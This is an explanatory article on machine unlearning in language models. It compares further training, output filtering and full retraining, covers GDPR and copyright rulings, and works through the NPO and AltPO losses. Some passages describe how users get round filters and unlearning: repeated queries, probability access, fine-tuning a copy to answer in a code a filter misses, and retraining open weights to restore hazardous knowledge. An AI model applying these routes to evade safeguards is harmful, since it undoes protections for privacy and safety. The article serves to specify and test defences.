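# Removing Information from a Trained AI Model: Further Training, Output Filtering and Full Retraining Compared

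## How a model holds information, and three ways to make it forget

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove information from an AI model after training, such as a private record, a copyrighted novel or instructions for making a poison. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, which learn from trillions of words of text. The three remedies are to train the model further until new learning overrides the old, to filter what it writes before a user reads it, and to train a new model on data without the unwanted items.

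### From text to weights

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. After "so long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a very low one. To produce text, software picks a word according to these probabilities, appends it, and has the model predict again. In practice, models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model calculates the probabilities using numbers called weights, or parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens.

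Training starts from random weights. The training program takes a passage from the data, has the model predict each word in turn, and computes the loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the actual next word. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η is a small constant. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, repeats this process across the whole dataset. Later stages, often called fine-tuning, continue it on smaller and more selective data, such as questions with good answers.

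Wilma Pruitt, a fictional person, was born in Duluth. Four documents in the training data mention her birthplace: a newspaper profile, a conference's speakers' page, a family-history website and her father's obituary. When training reaches the words "Pruitt was born in" in the profile, the model gives "Duluth" a tiny probability, and the correction raises it a little. Much later, training reaches the obituary, which is worded differently, and another correction raises the probability again. The resulting weights make "Duluth" probable when the input contains Pruitt's name and a question about her birth, though nobody has entered "Pruitt, birthplace, Duluth" as a record anywhere.

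In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed this process in a small model trained on biographies of invented people. The model first learned general statistics, such as which birthplaces are common. Its performance then plateaued at the level an ideal model would reach with no information about any individual, and the plateau lasted longer when the data contained more people. The model began to link particular people to particular places only after the plateau. During the plateau, it formed the circuits that look up a person's attributes from their name, and it uses those circuits for everyone in the dataset. So a model's recall of Pruitt's birthplace probably depends in part on circuits that also retrieve everyone else's.

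### Why there is no row to delete

A database stores Pruitt's birthplace in one row, which an administrator can delete without changing the rest. In a model, nobody can cleanly locate a training example among the weights and remove it, as *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out.

A fact can be hard to remove from a language model partly because the model may draw on several layers to retrieve it, and may have more than one way of doing so. A model processes its input through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers were needed for a given fact in two models with 8 billion weights each. They gave the model a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and, at chosen layers, swapped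 in the internal values it had computed for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need those layers for the fact. They used this test to find a minimal set of layers for each fact. For most facts the set contained several layers, often with gaps between them. Usually at least one alternative set, longer and deeper in the stack, could also produce the answer, although the model does not normally use it. Disabling one set may therefore leave the fact retrievable through another.

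*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes factual storage as "distributed but partially localizable", and a family of editing methods relies on this. One of them, ROME, picks out a layer that seems to encode a fact and overwrites the value stored there, but its update does not protect the other facts in the same block of weights. A successful edit is also limited evidence of where a fact is stored, because earlier research that Hochman and colleagues cite found that the best place to edit a fact is often not the place where tracing methods find it. An edit can therefore change the model's answer about Pruitt even if the old answer is stored elsewhere.

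Information is also hard to remove because each training update builds on all the updates before it, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues observe in *Machine Unlearning* (2019). Suppose the newspaper profile came up in the second week of training. Every later update started from weights that the profile had already shifted, so subtracting the profile's own update at the end would not undo its effects on the later ones. No efficient method exists for working out those effects. The developer can go back to an earlier state only if they saved a copy of the model from before the profile came up.

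### A text, a fact and an ability

A model's weights can store only a limited amount of information. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured this limit by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so anything a model retained had to be memorized. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. Their largest model had 1.5 billion weights, but if the figure holds for a model with 8 billion, that model can store about 3.6 gigabytes. Models of that size have trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits of capacity per token. Such a model can't store all its training data. It keeps some passages word for word, and otherwise retains only facts and patterns that recur.

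These are different things to remove, and their names are easy to confuse. Zucchet and colleagues distinguish the first two by using "memorization" for having the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" and "knowledge" for having the information in a form that does not depend on any sentence. A model can have one without the other. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with details such as birth city and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When each person had only one biography in one wording, the models could recite the biographies but answered almost none of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose sharply when the same facts came in several wordings and sentence orders. Mixing questions into the training from the start also worked.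 Probes of the models' internal values suggested that the model tied the birth city to the person's name when the wordings varied, and to the surrounding words of the biography when they did not.

Pruitt's birthplace appears in four wordings, so a model can probably use the fact, though four is not many. A model could therefore lose the ability to recite the obituary and still answer a question about where Pruitt was born.

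A general ability is harder to trace to particular sources. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had contributed to two models' answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, it almost never did. The influential documents for those questions tended to show how to do that type of problem, and the same documents mattered for many different questions. The method only approximates the effect of deleting a document and retraining, and it covered a sample of the training data. Still, the results fit the intuition that one can hope to list the sources of a fact but not those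 of an ability, which are spread throughout the training data.

In Pruitt's case, a model might recite her father's obituary, answer a question about her birthplace in its own words, or write a convincing biography of a Minnesotan it has no information about. An observer cannot always tell from the output which of these is happening. Morris and colleagues make the same point using addition. A model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before, so a correct output does not prove that the model memorized it.

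### What each remedy changes

Further training changes only the model's weights, moving many of them slightly. The developer continues the same kind of correction on the finished model, but with a new aim. The new examples might give Pruitt a different birthplace or answer the question with "I don't know". Alternatively, the program might reverse the sign of the correction so that "Duluth" becomes less probable with each step. The developer usually mixes in ordinary text as well, to preserve the model's other abilities.

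An output filter changes the system around the model. A separate program checks each draft answer, and if it finds Pruitt's name together with Duluth, it blocks or replaces the text before the user sees it. The weights do not change, so the model still gives "Duluth" the same probability. A simpler option is an instruction in the system prompt, the hidden text that an operator places before every conversation. Prompts change the context and the model's temporary internal activity, but Jurafsky and Martin stress that they do not update the weights. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, notes that a capable model can pretend quite well not to know who Harry Potter is. But with an obscure person, the operator has to describe the secret in the prompt to forbid it, and the model may then leak the prompt.

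In full retraining, the developer deletes the four documents from the dataset, draws new random weights and runs the whole training again, so no document about Pruitt's birth is ever used to adjust the new model's weights. Bogen and colleagues count this as removal, and use "suppression" for methods that only make an output less likely. They say the cost of full retraining is often prohibitive for today's largest models.

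### Forget set, retain set and reference model

The forget set is the data or facts that the model should lose, and the retain set is what it should keep. In the usual notation, given in *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026), D is the full training data, D_f is the forget set, and the retain set D_r is everything in D that is not in D_f. A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the original model. The reference model is A(D_r), which the same procedure produces without the forget set. Ideally, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), the unlearned model would be indistinguishable from this reference model.

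Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. A single set of weights therefore can't show whether unlearning has succeeded. Under the strict definition used by Bourtoule and colleagues, unlearning succeeds if the models it produces have the same distribution as models trained without the data to be removed.

For a real language model the reference usually does not exist, because making it would require the full retraining that further training is meant to avoid. Researchers get around this with artificial tasks. In *TOFU*, Maini and colleagues (2024) invented 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned a finished model on them. The forget set is the material on 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are fictitious, making a reference only requires fine-tuning a model on the remaining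 ones, as *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes. This allows a clean comparison, but the case is a convenient one because the model learned those authors late, from a short and complete list of texts. Pruitt's birthplace was learned during pretraining, from documents scattered among billions, and Liu considers pretraining data much harder to unlearn.

Pruitt would ask a company to forget her birthplace without naming the four files involved, so someone has to draw up that list. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a request about a person has to become a set of samples before any algorithm can work on it. If whoever compiles the set overlooks the obituary, the obituary stays in the retain set, and the reference model will learn from it too. The unlearned model could then match its reference perfectly and still give her birthplace as Duluth.

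### From the right to erasure to language models

The idea of unlearning is older than language models and owes much to European law. In 2014 the European Union's highest court recognized a "right to be forgotten", and by October Google had removed 171,183 links from its search results. Links are easy to remove, but companies had also derived models from people's data. In 2015 Cao and Yang, in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, asked what should happen to those models, and gave the field its name. They also saw reasons besides privacy to make a system forget. An attacker might have slipped false examples into a malware detector's training data, or a system might keep recommending things a user doesn't want. One member of their laboratory kept getting news about the quiz show "Jeopardy!" on his phone after a friend borrowed his laptop and searched for it, even though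 he had deleted the search.

Their solution suited the models of the time. Some learning methods depend on the data only through a few sums, so one can subtract a person's contribution from each sum and recompute the model. For one malware detector, this took less than a second, while retraining took over a day. But nobody has an efficient way to reduce neural networks to such sums, as Bourtoule and colleagues noted four years later. By then the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applied, and researchers commonly read its right to erasure (Article 17) as covering trained models as well as stored data. Whether it does is still disputed. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed splitting the training data among many small models, so that a deletion request would require retraining only one of them.

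Researchers were late to study unlearning in language models. *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models*, a survey from December 2023, reported that little work had been done on it. Within months there was much more, and it had a wider range of aims. In May 2024, Liu listed copyrighted and pay-walled text, toxic content and dangerous knowledge alongside private data. The models had changed too. Older models mostly sorted inputs into fixed categories, such as cat or dog, and after unlearning they could still choose only from those labels. A language model can write almost anything. Bogen and colleagues say this difference led the field to take on a second goal, controlling what a model produces as well as what went into it.

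## Setting the requirement: what must go, out of whose reach, and by what standard

When Pruitt asks a company to remove her birthplace from its model, she might mean that the company should never have trained on the four documents, or she might only want strangers to stop getting the answer from the chatbot. The company needs to find out which, because a remedy that fully meets one demand can fail the other. It also needs to settle who must be unable to get the information and what result would count as success.

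### Removal, suppression and five mismatches

A developer should remove information from the model if people object to its use in training, and suppress it if they object to its appearing in the model's answers. Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people hope to achieve with these methods and what the methods can do.

Suppression cannot replace removal when it matters what the company trained on. A filter may stop chatbot users from ever seeing "Duluth" again, but the obituary has still helped to set the weights. If a law requires the company to take the obituary out of the training data, the filter does not help it comply.

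Removal also does not guarantee suppression. A company can delete every document that contains a certain phone number and retrain, and the new model may still produce the number, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. Deleting more would make this less likely, but it is hard to know where to stop. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a company deletes all the copyrighted pictures of Spiderman that it can find, but photographs of people in Spiderman costumes may remain. The company could also delete everything about comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue, but it would then lose much that nobody wanted to remove.

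A model's outputs can also reveal information that the model doesn't hold, partly because users add information of their own. Suppose a company retrains a model without one patient's records. If a user types in the patient's address and a few other details, the model could still infer an illness from what it learned about similar people, and so reveal something private. Users can also paste deleted material into the prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if the company had never deleted it.

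Harm can also come from what a person does with an innocent answer. Someone who has most of a recipe for a toxic molecule may be missing only the details of one ordinary chemical reaction, which a chemistry student might also ask about. Unlearning affects what the model produces, but it can't control how people use its answers.

Both removal and suppression can also take out more than the developer intended. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarizes a meeting between researchers and data protection regulators, where experts warned that unlearning information about bioweapons could make a model worse at science in general, or even at writing essays.

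Bogen and colleagues suspect that in many cases suppression is what interested parties really care about. The experts at the 2025 meeting agreed that most developers were suppressing information with filters, and that neither retraining nor weight editing was yet routine. At least one of them objected that users can get around filters, and that what a model stores matters even if the model rarely outputs it. How much this objection matters depends largely on what people can do with the model.

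### Four levels of access

Most people who use a chatbot can only type questions and read the answers. A filter or further training could meet a suppression requirement for these users if it still works when they reword or repeat the question. Repeating a question can produce a different answer because the software picks each word partly by chance. If a fraction p of the answers gives Pruitt's birthplace, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance of seeing "Duluth" rises from 1% for a user who asks once to 95% for a user who asks 300 times.

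Some services also show the probabilities of the most likely next words. A user with this access does not need to ask 300 times, because one request shows that "Duluth" has a probability of 1%. The user can then put an invented name in the same sentence and see whether the probability drops. If a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, it will reproduce the whole passage with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about once in 194 attempts. Someone who can see the probabilities can work this out without getting the passage as an answer. A filter that checks only the finished text does not prevent this, so the provider would have to withhold the probabilities too. Even if the model usually gives another answer, further training would still have to lower the probability of "Duluth" to what it would be for a stranger.

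A third group of users can fine-tune the model through the provider's service. They upload examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and they query the copy without ever seeing its weights. If the provider removed the birthplace by further training, a little fine-tuning may bring it back, which is what a relearning test checks for. A filter helps only if the provider also applies it to the users' copy, and they might train that copy to answer in a code the filter misses. Full retraining is much safer against these users, because the new model has learned nothing from the four documents that fine-tuning could recover.

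Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has all of these options and can also inspect the model's internal values. Bogen and colleagues point out that such a model can't include a system-level filter. Developers who build products on it have to add one, and a person who wants the information will leave the filter out. Of the three remedies, only full retraining can meet a demanding requirement here, and the company has to retrain before release because it can't recall copies already downloaded. Even then, the new model may learn the birthplace from a near-duplicate that the company missed.

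These levels matter for suppression, but a demand for removal concerns what the company trained on, so it applies even if nobody outside the company can use the model.

### Erasure under European law

The right to erasure in Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has exceptions, including for legal obligations and some research. Companies normally have a month to respond to a request. California's privacy law allows 45 days, which can be extended to 90. Companies can't realistically retrain a large model for every request in that time.

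Data protection authorities have given different answers on whether the right applies to the model itself. Hamburg's authority argued in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. On that reading, Pruitt's rights cover what goes into the system and what comes out, but not the weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that December that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that authorities should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it or obtain such data by questioning it, using any means that people are reasonably likely to use. A model could therefore count as anonymous while the company offers it only through a chat window, but no longer do so once the company publishes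 the weights. The Board also said that where a company has processed data unlawfully, an authority might order it to erase part of the dataset or, in some cases, the whole model.

Even if the right does apply, it is unclear what would satisfy it. Bogen and colleagues see a precedent for suppression in a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court about Google's search engine. The court required Google to remove links from the versions for EU countries, but not from every version worldwide, and did not necessarily require it to delete the underlying data. Google's measures had to "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching the links by searching for the person's name. By analogy, a good filter for European users might be enough for Pruitt.

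Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026), in *Forget Me Not?*, are more doubtful. They think suppression and approximate retraining are often too imprecise to fully satisfy strict standards such as the GDPR's. They add that even a model that is statistically indistinguishable from one trained without the data may keep patterns that help someone identify the person the data is about.

The requirement probably depends largely on the complaint. If Pruitt objects that she never consented to the use of her data, Bogen and colleagues think that suppression may not address her objection, because the company has still used the data. It might then be acceptable for the model to infer things about her from other data that the company processed lawfully. If she objects to what the chatbot tells people, removal alone may not help her. A filter also has a drawback, since the company may have to keep a record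 of her birthplace to block it.

### Orders to delete a whole model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has sometimes made companies delete entire models. It accused Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, of misleading users about face recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos and the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed using its users' photos. The FTC obtained similar terms in 2022 from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without their parents' permission, and in 2023 from the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in its stores.

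Algorithmic disgorgement is a legal remedy that requires a company to give up its model. Filtering the model's outputs or training it further would not comply with such an order. The company may build a new model from data it can lawfully use, which amounts to full retraining with a larger forget set.

None of these three orders concerned a general-purpose language model, and all followed accusations against the company rather than a request from one person. According to Bogen and colleagues, requiring the deletion of a model trained on data from millions of people because one of them asked would probably be an extreme reading of Article 17. Hutson and colleagues want regulators to match the remedy to the harm, ordering targeted unlearning for lesser violations and deletion of the model for the worst ones.

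### When memorized text counts as a copy

Copyright law raises the different question of whether the weights themselves are an illegal copy. On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court decided that they can be. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. ChatGPT reproduced them in response to very simple prompts, such as a request for a song's refrain, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*. The court took this as proof that the weights contained the lyrics and did not require GEMA to show where. It also found that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining clearly did not apply, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

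The ruling is not final. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The appeal was still open on July 31, 2026, according to the music site laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026).

On that day the same Munich chamber went further in a case about Suno's music generator. The judgment, which Conventus Law describes in detail, is not final either. Suno argued that its weights could not hold even 1% of its training data. The court replied that GEMA claimed only that they held six songs. It decided that a model can contain a copy of a song without storing it exactly, much as an MP3 file still contains a song after discarding detail that listeners don't notice. GEMA had entered the lyrics, a style and a title, and left the melody to the model. GEMA had to repeat some prompts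 up to 176 times, but the court did not count repetition as steering the model, because the probabilities stay the same each time.

The court prohibited copying inside the model separately from copying in its outputs. A filter might stop the copying in the outputs, but the copy in the weights would remain. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) had already made a similar distinction. They say that a model has memorized a text if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model, and that such a model is a copy for copyright purposes. Whether users ever see the text depends on the design of the whole system.

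Others disagree with the Munich court. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reports that a British court ruled against the picture agency Getty Images in 2025, finding that an AI model had learned from the agency's photos without storing them. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a commentary on the OpenAI case, argues that the Munich court misunderstood machine learning and was wrong to call memorization "reproduction".

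In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that US courts will find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. They don't much like this result as policy, but consider it the most likely one under current law. If they are right, further training that makes a text hard to extract might be enough, even if traces of it remain in the weights. It would still be unclear whether a text that takes 176 attempts to extract counts as straightforward to extract.

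A ruling from the EU's highest court could settle the matter for Europe, and the Munich court expected one in *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian case about news articles. But in the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, dated November 3, 2026, the court's adviser recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training. He considered them hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. If the judges agree, the dispute over memorized text will probably have to wait for another case. Until then, a company with servers in Germany would be wise to assume that a filter is not enough for a text its model can reproduce.

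### Hazardous knowledge in open-weight models

No comparable body of rulings exists for dangerous knowledge. The demand to remove it comes mainly from governments, safety researchers and AI companies' own policies. A US executive order, since rescinded, addressed models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) suggested that unlearning could help remove such abilities.

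Such a demand is about what people could do with the model's help, which is hard to turn into a list of documents. A company can delete the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but Bogen and colleagues point out that people can derive formulas for toxic molecules from high school chemistry, which few would want a model to lack. Users can also supply missing information in their prompts, which the usual multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge don't cover.

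If the model's weights are open, the requirement must account for people who remove any safeguards and train the model further. In research that Bogen and colleagues cite, training on unrelated, harmless text was enough to restore a model's ability to answer questions about biological hazards after unlearning. "The model refuses to answer" is therefore a poor standard. It would be better to specify how much effort the model should withstand, for example the number of training examples and the computing budget a tester may use. The requirement should also name the abilities in biology and chemistry that the model must keep.

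### A specification for Pruitt's birthplace

Suppose the company offers a chatbot and a paid service that lets customers see the model's probabilities and fine-tune it. It has not released the weights. Pruitt writes that she never agreed to the use of her data and wants the chatbot to stop telling people where she was born, so she is asking for both removal and suppression. The company can't retrain within a month, so it sets a separate deadline for each.

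| Decision | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Documents | Delete the newspaper profile, the speakers' page, the family-history page and the obituary from the training data, with any copies or near-duplicates that a search finds. |
| Paraphrases | Cover every way of giving the birthplace, including "a Duluth native", a "yes" to "Was she born in Duluth?", her name in a list of people from Duluth, and answers in other languages. |
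| What must stay | Keep facts about Duluth, about other people named Pruitt, and about her work where other documents describe it. |
| Users | Protect against chatbot users, customers who see probabilities and customers who fine-tune. If the company later plans to release the weights, it must review the requirement first. |
| Deadlines | Suppress the birthplace within one month. Remove the documents' influence at the next full retraining, on a date that the company gives to Pruitt. |

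Some of these choices are debatable. The obituary is mostly about her father, so the company could cut one sentence and keep the rest, but deleting the whole page is simpler and loses little. A school newsletter that puts Pruitt in a Duluth kindergarten class is a harder case, because it does not mention her birthplace but a reader could guess it. Gray and Smith call this latent information, which no document states but a reader can work out from what the documents do state. The company leaves the newsletter in because a rule that covered every clue would have no clear limit, and it tells Pruitt so.

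The test has to fit the purpose of the removal. Gray and Smith say that a method meant to stop a model from reciting copyrighted text should be tested for recitation, while one meant to protect privacy should be tested for the facts, in any wording. For Pruitt, checking whether the model can still recite the obituary would therefore prove very little. The company instead writes 30 different questions about her birthplace and asks each one 20 times, for 600 answers.

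A model with no information about Pruitt might still guess Duluth for someone from Minnesota, so the company should not require that "Duluth" never appear. Instead, it asks the same questions about 50 invented Minnesotans and requires that the model name Duluth no more often for Pruitt than it typically does for them. If customers can still see the probabilities, the company compares those in the same way. It repeats both comparisons after a short round of fine-tuning. If the company relies on a filter, the filter should block any birthplace given for Pruitt, because if it blocked only Duluth, anyone who tried a few other cities could work out the answer.

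These tests can show only suppression. To show removal, the company needs records of how it made the new model: the list of files it trained on, the results of its searches for Pruitt's name, and proof that training started from random weights.

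## Further training: the methods step by step

The company has a month to stop its chatbot from naming Duluth, and one option is to train the model further. The developer chooses a loss that falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted material, and often runs only a few dozen or a few hundred updates. The methods differ mainly in which loss they use.

### Forgetting by accident

The crudest approach is to keep training the model on other text, which sometimes makes the old knowledge fade. Facts share weights, so an update for one text can disturb what the model learned from another. Lizzo and Heck (2026) note in *Unlearning in LLMs* that ordinary fine-tuning often damages unrelated abilities, an effect researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

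This is close to useless as a remedy, because nobody chooses what the model forgets. If the company trained its model on a year's worth of legal contracts, the model might get worse at poetry and still answer "Duluth". The contracts do not mention Pruitt's birth, so no update directly makes that answer less likely. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also cites five earlier studies reporting that knowledge from pretraining tends to survive later training.

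Deliberate methods therefore aim at a forget set. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of research up to August 2026, give a general formula for what most of them try to minimize:

J = λ_f·L_f + λ_r·L_r + γ·Ω

L_f is the forget loss, which falls as the model unlearns the forget set. L_r is the loss on the retain set, usually the ordinary prediction loss. Ω measures how far the model has moved from the original, and many methods leave it out. The developer sets the multipliers λ_f, λ_r and γ to weight the three terms.

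### Gradient ascent

The simplest forget loss is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed, which *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) proposed for language models:

L_GA = average over the forget set of log π_θ(y|x)

Here x is a prompt, y is the text to forget, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to y after x. Normal training minimizes −log π_θ(y|x), which makes y more likely. Minimizing L_GA makes y less likely, which increases the normal training loss, so the method is called "ascent".

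Suppose the question "Where was Wilma Pruitt born?" has only three possible answers: Duluth, Fargo and Chicago. The model gives each answer a score z, and the probability of an answer is e^z divided by the sum of e^z over all three. Scores of 2.08, 0 and 0 give Duluth 80% and the others 10% each. To keep the arithmetic short, this example assumes that training adjusts the scores directly instead of the weights that produce them.

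The derivative of log p(Duluth) with respect to Duluth's score is 1 − p(Duluth), and with respect to any other answer's score it is −p, where p is that answer's probability. With a step size of 1, gradient ascent therefore lowers Duluth's score by 0.2, to 1.88, and raises the other two by 0.1. The new probabilities are 74.8% for Duluth and 12.6% each for Fargo and Chicago.

Duluth's score falls by 1 − p at every step, so the steps get bigger as the answer gets less likely. At 80% the score falls by 0.2, and at 1% by 0.99. A model with no information about Pruitt would give each answer a probability of one third. Gradient ascent passes that point on the fifth step, and by the tenth Duluth is down to 0.02%. It then keeps lowering the score by almost 1 per step indefinitely, because log p has no minimum.

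The toy example has no other abilities to damage, but a real model's scores come from weights it also uses to answer every other question, so changing those weights without limit ruins its other answers. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls this catastrophic collapse. When the researchers tried gradient ascent on TOFU's invented authors, the model's general ability soon fell to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. Forgetting improved briefly and then got worse too, because a model that writes gibberish does not resemble one that never saw those authors.

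### Adding a retain set

The usual first repair is to train on material worth keeping at the same time. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write this method, gradient difference, as:

L_GD = −L_forget + α·L_retain

Both losses on the right are ordinary prediction losses, one on the forget set and one on the retain set. The retain coefficient α sets how strongly the developer protects the retain set, and α = 0 gives plain gradient ascent. For Pruitt, the retain set might include articles about Duluth, biographies of other people named Pruitt and a lot of ordinary text.

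Another version of the retain loss compares the model's predictions with those it made before the further training. At each position in the retained text, it sums p_new·log(p_new/p_old) over all possible next tokens, which gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The sum is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical. Minimizing this loss encourages the model to keep all its earlier predictions on the retained text, including the wrong ones.

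The two halves of the loss can push the same weight in opposite directions. *SoK*, a survey (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), describes several ways to reduce this conflict. One scales the two corrections to equal length before combining them, so that neither dominates. Another freezes the weights that matter most to the retained material.

None of this gives −L_forget a lower bound. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to forget 1% of the TOFU data, gradient ascent performed best at the sixth update and then deteriorated drastically, with or without a retain loss.

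### Negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) changes the forget loss so that it flattens out. Zhang and colleagues derived it from a method of preference training in which a developer gives the model pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO uses only the rejected ones:

L_NPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (π_θ(y|x)/π_0(y|x))^β)

π_0 is the original model before unlearning. (Papers on NPO call it the "reference model", although it did train on the forget set.) The constant β, greater than zero, controls how quickly the loss flattens. As the probability of y falls toward zero, the fraction vanishes and the loss approaches log 1, which is zero. It can't go lower.

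The correction is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a factor W:

W = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_0^β)

At the start the two models are identical and W is 1. Once "Duluth" has dropped from 80% to 1%, with β = 1, W is about 0.025, so NPO lowers its score by 0.024 where gradient ascent would lower it by 0.99. In the toy example, the probability of "Duluth" develops as follows:

| Updates | Gradient ascent | NPO (β = 1) |
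|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 5.8% |
| 20 | 7 in 100 billion | 1.9% |

Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple classifier. The classifier's distance from the original grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. In practice they add a retain loss to NPO as well.

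The table shows that NPO passes the one-third mark by the fifth update too, and by the twentieth the model avoids "Duluth" far more than a model with no information would. NPO slows this overshoot but doesn't prevent it, because no part of the method sets the behavior of a model with no information as the target.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, found fault with the start of the process. Because W begins at 1 for every text, NPO at first behaves like gradient ascent and can do much of its damage then. It also pushes just as hard on texts that the model barely remembers as on those it knows by heart. Their variant, SimNPO, drops the comparison with the original model and takes the length of the text into account:

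L_SimNPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + e^γ·π_θ(y|x)^(β/|y|))

|y| is the number of tokens in y, and γ is an optional margin, usually 0, that makes the forgetting stricter. Take a one-token answer with β = 1. If the original model gave it a probability of 80%, SimNPO starts with a factor of 0.89, and if only 10%, with a factor of 0.18. NPO would start at 1 in both cases. SimNPO also pushes harder on short answers, which NPO forgot less well in their tests, and a birthplace is a short answer.

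*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that without the comparison, no term in SimNPO's forget loss limits drift, so the model often strays from the original and loses much of its ability, even with a retain loss. However, Fan and colleagues had found that models trained with SimNPO kept slightly more ability than those trained with NPO. A developer should probably try both methods on the model in question.

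### Training on substitute answers

The losses so far push the model away from an answer without training it to give another. The alternative is ordinary training on a replacement ỹ for the unwanted text y, with the loss −log π_θ(ỹ|x). This loss can't fall below zero, unlike the gradient ascent loss, which can decrease without limit.

Choosing ỹ is the hard part. A model trained to answer "I don't know" can start giving that answer to other questions too, and Zhang and colleagues saw this happen with common-sense questions. Training on "Fargo" would teach the model to state a falsehood about Pruitt with confidence. Deeb and Roger spread the training over every wrong choice of a multiple-choice question so that the model wouldn't learn a single false answer, but in their tests this lowered accuracy less than gradient difference did.

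Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024), in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, combine substitutes with NPO. Their method, AltPO, first asks the original model itself to write several plausible answers that change the facts. It then uses them as the preferred answers that NPO lacks:

L_AltPO = (2/β) · average of log(1 + (r_f/r_a)^β) + w·L_retain

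r_f is the probability of the true answer divided by its probability in the original model, and r_a is the same ratio for the substitute. The multiplier w sets the weight of the retain loss. The loss falls when the true answer becomes less likely or the substitute more likely.

Mekala and colleagues developed AltPO after closely examining the answers other methods produced. Zhang and colleagues had described NPO's answers as fluent but wrong. In the largest test by Mekala's group, however, another model judged only about a fifth of NPO's answers about forgotten authors to be sensible and consistent with the question, compared with 86% of AltPO's. The standard scores had missed this because they measured the probabilities of prepared sentences, not the quality of the model's own answers. Nonsensical answers can also compromise privacy, because if a chatbot writes nonsense only when someone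 asks about Wilma Pruitt, people can tell that the company has deleted something about her.

AltPO still teaches the model to invent birthplaces. Using several substitutes lowers the model's confidence in each one, and Mekala and colleagues suggest that additional software could then screen out low-confidence answers.

### Scrambling internal values

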